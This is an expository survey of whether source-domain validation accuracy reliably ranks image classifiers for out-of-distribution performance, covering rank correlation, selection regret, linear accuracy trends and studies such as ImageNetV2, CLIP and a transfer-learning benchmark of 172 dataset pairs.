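# How well in-distribution validation accuracy ranks models for out-of-distribution performance

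## Choosing among trained models without target data

Model selection is the step at which a developer who has trained several models decides which one to keep. In ordinary supervised learning, the developer sets aside part of the labelled data, measures each model's accuracy on that part, and keeps the model with the highest score. This assumes that the model will be used on data of the same kind, which is often not the case. For example, a hospital may run a diagnostic classifier on its own scans when the manufacturer trained it on scans from elsewhere. The manufacturer had to choose among its trained models with labelled data from the place of training (the source) but none from the place of use (the target).

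Most developers without target data still choose models by their accuracy on source data. Studies have found that the source and target rankings are nearly the same on some datasets but unrelated or reversed on others.

*Source accuracy*, also called in-distribution (ID) accuracy, is the share of source examples held out from training that a model classifies correctly. *Target accuracy*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, is the same share on data from a distribution not used in training. The *candidate pool* is the set of models to choose from. They may differ in architecture, training method, random seed, when training stopped, or *hyperparameters*, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the size of each learning step. For example, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, built pools of 64 candidates that differed only in six hyperparameters.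 *Source validation* means choosing the candidate with the highest source accuracy.

The standard way to train a model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average error on the pooled training data. *Domain generalization* methods use training data from several labelled groups, or domains, such as different hospitals or drawing styles. They look for patterns that hold in all of these domains, in the hope that the patterns will also hold in an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software suite for comparing these methods. DomainBed's version of source validation, "training-domain validation", holds back part of every training domain, pools these parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled set. When models were chosen this way, ERM did about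 as well as the domain generalization methods.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any rule for choosing them needs an assumption about how the target relates to the source, and a developer without target data cannot check that assumption.

### Two ways for the data to change

A model can do well on the source by relying on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the source but not in the target, where it may predict the opposite label. Image backgrounds and surface textures are common examples.

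*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of shift in the features that do not determine the label. A *diversity shift* occurs when the target contains features or styles that the source lacks, or the reverse, as when a driving system trained on dry summer roads encounters snow. A *correlation shift* occurs when a feature is present in both but its relation to the label changes. If nearly every duck in a photographer's archive floats on water and nearly every sparrow sits in a tree, a classifier can tell them apart by background alone. In a city park where ducks walk under the trees and sparrows bathe in the pond, both backgrounds are still present, but they no longer go with the same birds.

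The formal definitions follow this closely. Let p and q be the source and target distributions, z a value of some feature that does not determine the label, and y a label. Then

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over the values z that occur in only one of the two distributions;

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over the values z that occur in both.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either the source or the target. Nobody can list the relevant features of a photograph in advance, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell source examples from target examples and estimated both quantities on the features it had learned. In most datasets, one kind of shift dominates. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Correlation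 shift dominates in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training but has the opposite correlation in the test data. On that dataset, models with higher source accuracy can have lower target accuracy.

### Losing accuracy and losing the order

Discussions of shifted data often conflate three questions: how much accuracy the models lose on the target data, whether their ranking stays the same, and whether the model that ranks first on the source data is a good one to use.

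Models can lose a lot of accuracy on new data and still rank in almost the same order. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, equivalent to roughly five years of progress in the field, but stayed in nearly the same order. The model that ranked first on the old set came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2% there, so choosing the old leader would have lost almost no accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, later found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were tightly correlated on many other shifts, despite wide gaps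 between the two.

Ye and colleagues measured a non-trivial correlation shift between the old and new ImageNet photographs, so the presence of such a shift does not necessarily disrupt the ranking of models.

Call a model's source accuracy minus its target accuracy its *fall*. A model that leads a rival on the source loses that lead on the target exactly when its fall exceeds the rival's by more than the lead. If every model falls by 30 points, the ranking stays the same. If the leader falls by 3 points and its rival by 1, the rival overtakes it whenever the lead was less than 2 points. Measuring source accuracy more precisely does not prevent such a swap. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point for biological data, that deployment can be much harder than validation without harming selection, and that selection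 suffers when the shift changes which model is best.

Classical theory is of limited help in choosing between models. It bounds the difference between a model's source and target accuracy by some distance d between the two distributions. Each model's target accuracy can therefore be up to d above or below its source accuracy, so the bound guarantees the order of two models only if their source accuracies are more than 2d apart. If d is 15 points, the guarantee covers only pairs more than 30 points apart, where the choice is already clear.

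A small drop in accuracy does not make a model a good choice. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested rules for picking the model with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. They caution that such a rule can favour a model that is worse on both. A classifier that scores 50% on the source and 49% on the target has a gap of only one percentage point, but it is wrong about half the time on both.

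### Spearman's rho and selection regret

*Spearman's rho* measures how well two orderings agree. Rank the n models by source accuracy, rank them again by target accuracy, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of model i. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

The value is +1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

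*Selection regret* measures what the choice costs:

regret = (target accuracy of the best model in the pool) − (target accuracy of the model chosen).

A regret of zero means that source validation selected the best candidate. Zaveri calls this quantity "target regret", and Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call it "simple regret" in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*. Regret compares the selected model only with the others in the pool, so if all the models are about equally bad, regret is low whichever one the developer picks.

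Many studies of shifted data report R² instead of rho. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, and it suits model selection poorly. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using scores that other researchers had designed to predict target accuracy from unlabelled target images. Each statistic behaves the same way on these scores as on source accuracies.

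On photographs of everyday objects, R² was 0.912 but rho was only 0.475. A few models with accuracies below 40% lay far from the rest and determined the slope of the line, while the score ranked the remaining models poorly. On art paintings, R² was 0.881 but rho was −0.911, so a developer who chose the model with the highest score would probably have picked one of the least accurate in the pool. R² was still high because squaring removes the sign of the correlation. On product images, R² was only 0.475 but rho was 0.793, because accuracy rose with the score along a curve. The curve does not harm selection, which uses only the order of the models.

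A weakness of rho is that it counts a swap between the two worst models the same as a swap between the two best. It also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy are lost in a swap, which only regret does.

### Six models

Take a pool of six models with the following accuracies, in per cent. Rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Fall | Source rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
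| A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 58 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 91 | 66 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 92 | 62 | 30 | 1 | 3 |

Only D and F change rank, each by two places, so the squared rank differences sum to 8 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. R² is higher, at 0.92. By both measures, source accuracy looks like a sound guide to target accuracy.

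F has the highest source validation accuracy but scores 62% on the target, while D scores 70%, so choosing F gives a regret of 8 points. F leads D by 2 points on the source, but its accuracy falls 10 points more than D's from source to target, which accounts for the 8-point regret. The target ranking of the best three models reverses their source ranking, so rho for those three alone is −1.

The correlation is respectable because of A, B and C, which source accuracy ranks correctly but nobody would choose. If D, E and F stay the same and only the number of correctly ranked weak models below them changes, rho is 0.20 with one weak model, 0.60 with two, 0.95 with seven and 0.99 with seventeen, while the regret remains 8 points.

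Source validation can also pick the best model even when it ranks the full set poorly. If the same six models, A to F, had target accuracies of 66, 62, 58, 50, 40 and 70, rho would drop to −0.14, but source validation would pick F, which is now the best model, so the regret would be zero.

Zaveri describes the pattern in the table as a general risk, since a selection score can reject clearly poor configurations and still reverse the order of the few strong ones. Kwon and colleagues give a real example from a related problem, where a developer chooses among image-and-text models with only a written description of the target task. On one image dataset, of two selection methods, the one that did worse on both of the usual ranking measures was the one that picked the best model.

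### How the make-up of the pool changes the correlation

A correlation depends on the range of the data as well as on the relation between the variables. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, illustrate this with body mass index and waist measurements. The correlation was 0.82 across the whole sample, but lower within each of four bands of body mass index. The relation between the two measures was the same throughout, but each band contained less variation in body mass index, which could therefore account for less of the variation in waist measurements.

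The correlation also depends on how much source accuracy varies within the pool of models. Suppose target accuracy equals source accuracy minus a constant, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pool's source accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92. In a pool of well-tuned models with a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. A study that includes ten-year-old architectures and half-trained networks will therefore tend to report a higher correlation than a study of carefully tuned candidates, even if the shift affects both pools in the same way. Developers usually make their final choice from a pool like the second one.

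A low correlation among models with similar in-distribution accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the relation no longer holds. Narrowing the range of accuracies pulls the correlation towards zero but does not by itself make it negative. A consistent reversal among the best models needs another cause, such as a spurious feature that the highest-scoring models rely on more heavily. Three models are too few to show such a reversal, since a random ordering of three is an exact reversal one time in six.

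Mixing different groups of models can even change the sign of a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared language models' scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test. Across 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, but in a selected subset of 188 it was −0.64. They attribute the difference to model size. Neither test is a target for the other, but mixing small and large models can have the same effect on the correlation between source and target accuracy.

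Yu and colleagues found that rho for a prediction score can differ greatly between the whole pool of models and the models the score places highest. For one of their scores, rho was 0.952 over all models but 0.455 among the roughly ten it placed highest. For another score on another dataset, rho was 0.417 over all models and 0.927 among the top group. A developer relying on the full-pool figures would have trusted the wrong score for ordering strong candidates.

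Large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate a single correlation over all runs. As a partial remedy, Nakai and colleagues group runs that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, compute a rank correlation within each group, and average the results.

Adding weak models to the pool does not change regret, but regret is hard to compare across datasets because a loss of 8 points is more serious when the candidates span 10 points than when they span 50. Dividing regret by the span accounts for this but makes the result depend on the weak models again. In the six-model pool, the target accuracies span 30 points, so the scaled regret is 0.27. Adding one broken model with 10% target accuracy lowers it to 0.13, even though the developer's choice is the same. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure the span from the lowest accuracy that a standard box plot would not mark as an outlier.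 This rule excludes the broken model, so the scaled regret is 0.27 again.

Near the top of a well-tuned pool, the source ranking may also be partly noise. With 1,000 held-out examples, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so a developer could not reliably order D, E and F on the source. When models match on the source but differ on the target, the problem is called *underspecification*. If D, E and F were truly tied on the source, source validation would amount to picking one of them at random, with an average regret of 4 points, half the regret from following the measured ranking.

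## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and wildlife photographs: accuracies along a line

Source and target rankings agree most closely in studies of ordinary image classifiers. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, they also rebuilt that of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In both cases a straight line relates the models' old and new accuracies, in per cent:

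CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that the more accurate models lost less accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. This is evidence against years of tuning on the same public test sets having inflated the newer models' scores, because those models would have fallen further than the older ones.

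*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Among models with standard training, the fit had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 (the rebuilt test set), 0.95 on ObjectNet (objects photographed from unusual angles and against random backgrounds), and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. The line bent sharply on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance on this set, so their order on it means little, while among stronger models accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

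### Three thousand models

To learn how far the pattern extends, Miller and colleagues trained models on a source dataset, measured each one on source and target test sets, and plotted the two scores against each other. The study included more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, some of them of partly trained versions. The models ranged from modern neural networks to nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression on raw pixels.

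YCB-Objects contains computer-rendered images of objects, and a model must estimate each object's position and orientation. The target images have different background textures. FMoW-WILDS contains satellite images in 62 categories of land and building use. Its source images date from 2002 to 2013 and its target images from 2016 to 2018. The target score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, usually Africa. iWildCam-WILDS contains wildlife photographs from 243 automatic cameras, and its target photographs come from 48 other cameras.

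| Source | Target | Models | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (second rebuilt test set) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (nine shared classes) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
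| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | New textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The iWildCam scores are averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, which makes the scores noisy and may partly explain the weak fit in the last row.

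The *probit scale* replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area under it to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. A straight line on the ordinary scale works less well over a wide range of accuracies. For instance, the CIFAR-10 line of Recht and colleagues predicts a new accuracy of zero for any model that scored 43% on the old test set, although random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. On ImageNetV2, the R² rises from 0.98 on the ordinary scale to 1.00 (rounded) on the probit scale. Changing the scale never alters a ranking, because a higher accuracy always has a higher probit.

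In the experiments most relevant to model selection, Miller and colleagues varied the things a developer usually varies. They changed the depth of the networks, the learning rate and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). They also tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data and trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 as small as 1,000 images. Each change moved models along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99.

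These pools contain some very poor models, which raises R², as the previous section explained. The distance of individual models from the line is more informative. Mania and Sra (*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, 2020) fitted a probit line to 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested, and the largest distance from the line was about one percentage point. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ERM models stay within one point of the curve on several of their shifts.

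If that holds, selection regret cannot exceed 2 points. The selected model, which has the highest source accuracy, scores at most 1 point below the curve. Every other model has a lower source accuracy, so it can score at most 1 point above the curve's height at the selected model's position. This is a strong guarantee for a pool whose target accuracies span 30 points, but it guarantees nothing about the order of models in a well-tuned pool that spans only 2 points.

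The line also depends on how a developer sets aside the source test data. An earlier version of iWildCam split photographs from the training cameras at random between the training set and the source test set. The cameras shoot in bursts, so the source test set contained near-copies of training photographs. The correlation was far weaker with that split, and fine-tuned models with almost the same high source score had widely different target scores. A split by date produced the line in the table. Some training settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the difference.

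However, a line fit the accuracies poorly for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. In a later study of 172 pairs of datasets, the accuracies fell along a line for only some pairs.

### The line in a simple Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues offer a small mathematical model in which the line appears. Take two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A source example x has mean yμ, where μ is a vector, plus normal noise with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, so it is right whenever y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. Therefore

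source accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the classifier's source probit is θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

In the target, let the class means be ±αμ and the noise variance γ²σ², with α and γ positive. The same calculation gives

target probit = αθᵀμ / (γσ‖θ‖) = (α/γ) × source probit.

The ratio does not depend on the weights θ, so every linear classifier lies on the same line through the origin, with slope α/γ, however it is trained.

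Suppose α/γ = 0.5, because the classes have moved closer together or the noise has grown. A classifier with 97.7% source accuracy has a source probit of 2 and a target probit of 1, so its target accuracy is 84.1%. A classifier with 84.1% source accuracy has a source probit of 1 and a target probit of 0.5, so its target accuracy is 69.1%. The first loses about 14 points and the second 15, and they keep their order. On the ordinary scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1.1, so a slope above 1 like those of Recht and colleagues can arise even when every probit is halved.

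The theorem of Miller and colleagues covers a more general shift, in which the class mean also moves by an amount β in a random direction among d dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

| target probit − (α/γ) × source probit | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The line is exact when β is zero. Otherwise, the deviation from it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including that of the classifier's weights.

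The remaining deviation can still change the ranking of models with similar source accuracy. In the paper's simulation, d was 100,000, σ about 0.032, α 0.7, β 0.5 and γ 1. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.14 probits, so a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy has a target accuracy between 90% and 94%. The theorem therefore does not rule out that two models one percentage point apart on the source swap ranks on the target. However, classifiers with similar weights deviate by similar amounts, so they are less likely to swap than the bound alone suggests.

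This analysis assumes that the classifier is independent of the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the weights can move the data against them. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues replaced the random shift with a step against one chosen classifier, 0.03 times as long as the original. By the formula above, this lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 0.47 probits, or almost 10 points at a target accuracy of 92%. A classifier with unrelated weights would lose almost nothing.

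### When the noise changes shape

The derivation also assumed that the noise keeps its shape. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the source noise, which records how much the noise varies in each direction. If the target covariance is a multiple of Σ, every probit shrinks by the same factor and the line survives. Now add equal noise of variance s² in every direction, so that the target covariance is Σ + s²I. The squared ratio of the source probit to the target probit becomes

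1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ),

which depends on θ unless the source noise was already equal in all directions. Classifiers then lose different amounts, and the largest losses go to those that rely on directions in which the source had little noise.

A distribution shift can reverse a ranking even when the data have only two features. In one example, feature 1 has class means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and feature 2 has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only feature 1 has a source probit of 2, or 97.7% accuracy, and one that uses only feature 2 has a source probit of 1, or 84.1%. Adding noise with variance 1 to both features lowers the first classifier's probit to 0.2/√1.01, or 0.20, and its accuracy to 58%. The second's probit falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, and its accuracy to 76%. Choosing by source validation accuracy would therefore select the first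 classifier, which is 18 points less accurate on the noisy data.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on photographs. When they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.93. This is good evidence that the shape of the covariance matters for noise, but Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the theory cannot yet predict which real shifts will produce a line.

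### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra explain the line using one assumption about the models and one about the data. Neither assumption involves normal distributions or linear classifiers.

The premise about the models is that a weaker model rarely classifies an image correctly when a stronger one gets it wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. If it never happened, the stronger model's lead in accuracy would equal the share of images that only it classifies correctly.

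The premise about the data is that such groups of images keep roughly the same share when the distribution changes. This is much weaker than assuming that the two distributions are similar in every respect. For any three models, Mania and Sra sort the images by which of the three classify them correctly. They leave out the images that all three get right or all three get wrong, since these move the three accuracies up or down together, which leaves six groups. Each group's share of ImageNetV2 was at least 0.69 times its share of ImageNet minus 0.5 percentage points, and at most 1.38 times its share of ImageNet plus 0.8 points.

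When both premises hold, one model's lead over another on the source carries over to the target in rough proportion, so the accuracies stay near a line. Mania and Sra use two invented examples to show that neither premise is enough alone. Each example starts with three models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on the source.

- In the first example, no weaker model is ever right where a stronger one is wrong, but the groups of images change their shares freely. The target accuracies can then be 50%, 90% and 90%, far from a line.
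- In the second, the shares change no more than they did between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make their mistakes independently. The target accuracies can then be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model drops below the weakest.

The measured figures also imply how large a lead on ImageNet must be to guarantee that the stronger model stays ahead on ImageNetV2. If the stronger model were right on every image the weaker one got right, a lead of more than about 4 points would be enough. If the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong on 5% of images, the lead must be nearly 9 points. The actual ImageNet ranking was much more stable than these thresholds guarantee, so the premises explain the broad order of the models better than the order of the best few. Mania and Sra also do not explain why trained networks make such similar mistakes.

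### Models above the line

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. If L(x) is the target accuracy that the line predicts for a model with source accuracy x, then

effective robustness = target accuracy − L(source accuracy).

*Effective robustness* is a model's height above the line. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models. It removes the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results on two shifted test sets, because models that do better in-domain tend to do better on both.

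Neither high effective robustness nor a small drop in accuracy is enough reason to choose a model. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames. But among ResNet-50 networks on the same test, those trained this way had target accuracies 8.5 points lower on average than the ordinary version.

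Source validation becomes unreliable when the candidate pool contains models from two different lines. The best-known example involves CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP can classify photographs *zero-shot*, meaning without training on labelled examples of the task, by comparing each image with written descriptions of the classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted photographs by up to 75%.

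*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. If an ordinary model scored 80% on ImageNet and a zero-shot CLIP model scored 76%, those losses would bring them to 68% and 70% on ImageNetV2. Choosing between them by ImageNet validation accuracy would then select the model that does worse on ImageNetV2.

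Fang and colleagues then investigated why CLIP was above the line. CLIP differed from earlier models in the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the use of captions in training, the use of text to describe the classes, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images and compared training on that text with training on the usual class labels, using the same images. The caption-trained models stayed roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line. They also trained a network without a language model on the images of a large captioned collection, using the captions only to look up class names, and it matched the accuracy of CLIP-style training. They conclude that CLIP is above the line because its training images are more diverse, and that language helps mainly by making such a collection easy to assemble.

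Later work on CLIP fits this conclusion. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found high robustness in zero-shot models pretrained on any of several large web collections, but not in those pretrained on the captioned ImageNet images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that filtering CLIP's training data changed effective robustness on artistic renditions and sketches but barely affected it on natural photographs, which the filter had left in the data. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP's advantage on seven natural shifts but not on ImageNet images with synthetic corruptions.

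Training on more data does not by itself move a model above the line. Models trained on random subsets of the same data fall on the same line, and even a different, much larger dataset may not help. Taori and colleagues found that one network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, while another trained on the same collection reached 1.1.

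The effect of pretraining also depends on the task. Miller and colleagues *fine-tuned* networks pretrained on ImageNet by training them further on the source data. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks scored higher on both source and target but stayed on the same line as the models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which pretraining data can carry information about the direction of the shift.

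### Stopping early in fine-tuning

A pretrained model may rise above the line during fine-tuning and then return to it. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured pretrained networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, although some remained on ObjectNet and on artistic renditions. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets. Networks trained from random weights never rose noticeably above the line.

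At their peak, these networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that no other model in the comparison got right. They violate the first premise of Mania and Sra because they are often right where more accurate models are wrong.

Andreassen and colleagues found that target accuracy kept rising as effective robustness fell, because the gain in source accuracy more than made up for the loss of height above the line. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak of effective robustness would therefore give up target accuracy. Within such a run, the model with the higher source validation accuracy is still the better one. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that source and target accuracy moved together late in training, both declining slightly after convergence. Across seven fine-tuning methods, target accuracy ranged from 61% when only the final layer was trained to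 73% when the whole network was.

Comparing models across runs is risky because one candidate may be a zero-shot or briefly tuned model and another a fully tuned one. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high source accuracy, and none worked.

### Recent comparisons of pretrained models

Whether one line fits differently pretrained models depends largely on the target dataset. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models that had learned their features from images without labels. Their accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.99, and their ranks changed only slightly. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was only about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. At 0.6, ImageNet accuracy is still informative, but a developer could easily pick the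 wrong model from among the leaders.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the images, and larger models did better. Among DeiT3 models, a family of vision transformers, the larger models' advantage on the target came from their higher source accuracy. When the analysis held source accuracy constant, the correlation between size and target accuracy turned negative, at −0.36.

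Across families, pretraining seems to matter more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared 326 image classifiers, and most of the 15 most accurate on shifted data were vision-language models (relatives of CLIP). Some of these may also lead on ImageNet, so the list alone does not show that ImageNet accuracy would have ranked them lower.

For models trained on web-scale data, it is also less clear what counts as the source. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that the older shifted test sets were designed to differ from ImageNet. A model trained on billions of web images may have seen many sketches and paintings, so a test set of sketches may not be out-of-distribution for it. In that case, ImageNet is just one more dataset, and accuracy on it no longer measures performance on the kind of data the model learned from, which was the reason for using source validation.

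## Fine-tuned image models on 172 pairs of datasets

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet studies left open how often source and target accuracy fall along a line on other kinds of images. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks and tested them on a much wider range of shifts. They found a clear line on only some of the datasets.

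The study used 36 datasets, grouped into ten tasks. Datasets within a task have the same classes but different kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one dataset, the source, then measured its accuracy on held-out source images and on every other dataset in the task, the targets. A task with four datasets gives 4 × 3 = 12 source-target pairs, and the ten tasks together give 172.

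The networks covered nine architectures, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks built only from fully connected layers. Some were trained on the full source dataset, others on only 100 or 10 images per class (the *few-shot* settings). Fine-tuning changed either all the weights or only the final layer, and used one of three schemes for augmenting the training images.

Wenzel and colleagues also ran a preliminary search on three of the 36 datasets to choose two more hyperparameters, the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. They tried four learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.05 and four training lengths from 3 to 1,000 passes. They kept the two lowest learning rates and the lengths of 10 and 100 passes because these performed best, and checked that every architecture reached its best result with one of the four remaining combinations. The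 main study therefore left out most of the settings that worked badly in the preliminary search.

### Why the pairs need separate correlations

For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues computed Spearman's rho between the networks' source errors and target errors (error is 100% minus accuracy). They then averaged these values, giving each task equal weight. A plain average would give more than half the weight to one task, SVIRO, which supplies 90 of the 172 pairs. SVIRO contains computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models.

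Pooling all the networks into one correlation would have been misleading, because some dataset pairs are easier than others. Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on an easy source dataset and 84%, 82% and 80% on its target. On a harder pair, three other models score 50%, 52% and 54% on the source and 34%, 32% and 30% on the target. Within each pair, the target ranking reverses the source ranking, so rho is −1. Across all six models, however, rho is 0.54 and R² is 0.98. These pooled figures mostly reflect the difference in difficulty between the pairs, so they don't help a developer choose a model for either one.

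Rho between source error and target error averaged 0.49 across the tasks. The scatter plots look more like a mixture of tasks with rho near 1 and tasks with rho near 0 than like a moderate correlation on the typical task. An even split between the two kinds would give about the same average.

### Four patterns

Wenzel and colleagues plotted source accuracy against target accuracy for every pair of datasets, using networks with all weights fine-tuned on the full source dataset. A complete plot has 108 networks, one for each combination of nine architectures, three augmentation schemes and four settings of learning rate and training length. They describe four typical patterns in these plots.

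Among networks fine-tuned on clip art and tested on sketches, both from the DomainNet collection, those with higher accuracy on clip art clearly tend to have higher accuracy on sketches. Source validation accuracy therefore works for ranking these models, though it is less reliable when their source accuracies are nearly equal.

Networks fine-tuned on the sketches in PACS and tested on its photographs have almost the same source accuracy but very different target accuracies, so they form a vertical line when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy. This pattern shows underspecification, so choosing among the leading models by source validation accuracy is nearly random.

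When the source is DomainNet's infographics and the target is its quick drawings, target accuracy is close to zero whatever the source accuracy, so plotting one against the other gives a low horizontal line. Regret is small because no model does well on the target. A developer in this position needs different training data or a different method, but can't tell that from source accuracy.

**No clear trend.** Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. Among networks fine-tuned on location 46 and tested on location 38, source accuracy varies but has almost no relation to target accuracy. This case is more misleading than the vertical line, because a model can be clearly ahead on the source and still do no better on the target.

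The pattern depends largely on the task:

| Task | Images | Pairs | Usual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIRO | Computer-generated rear seats of ten car models | 90 | Vertical line |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 30 | Rising line |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images and photographs | 12 | Rising line |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12 | Rising or vertical line |
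| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 12 | Rising or vertical line |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife at four camera locations | 12 | Horizontal line or no trend |
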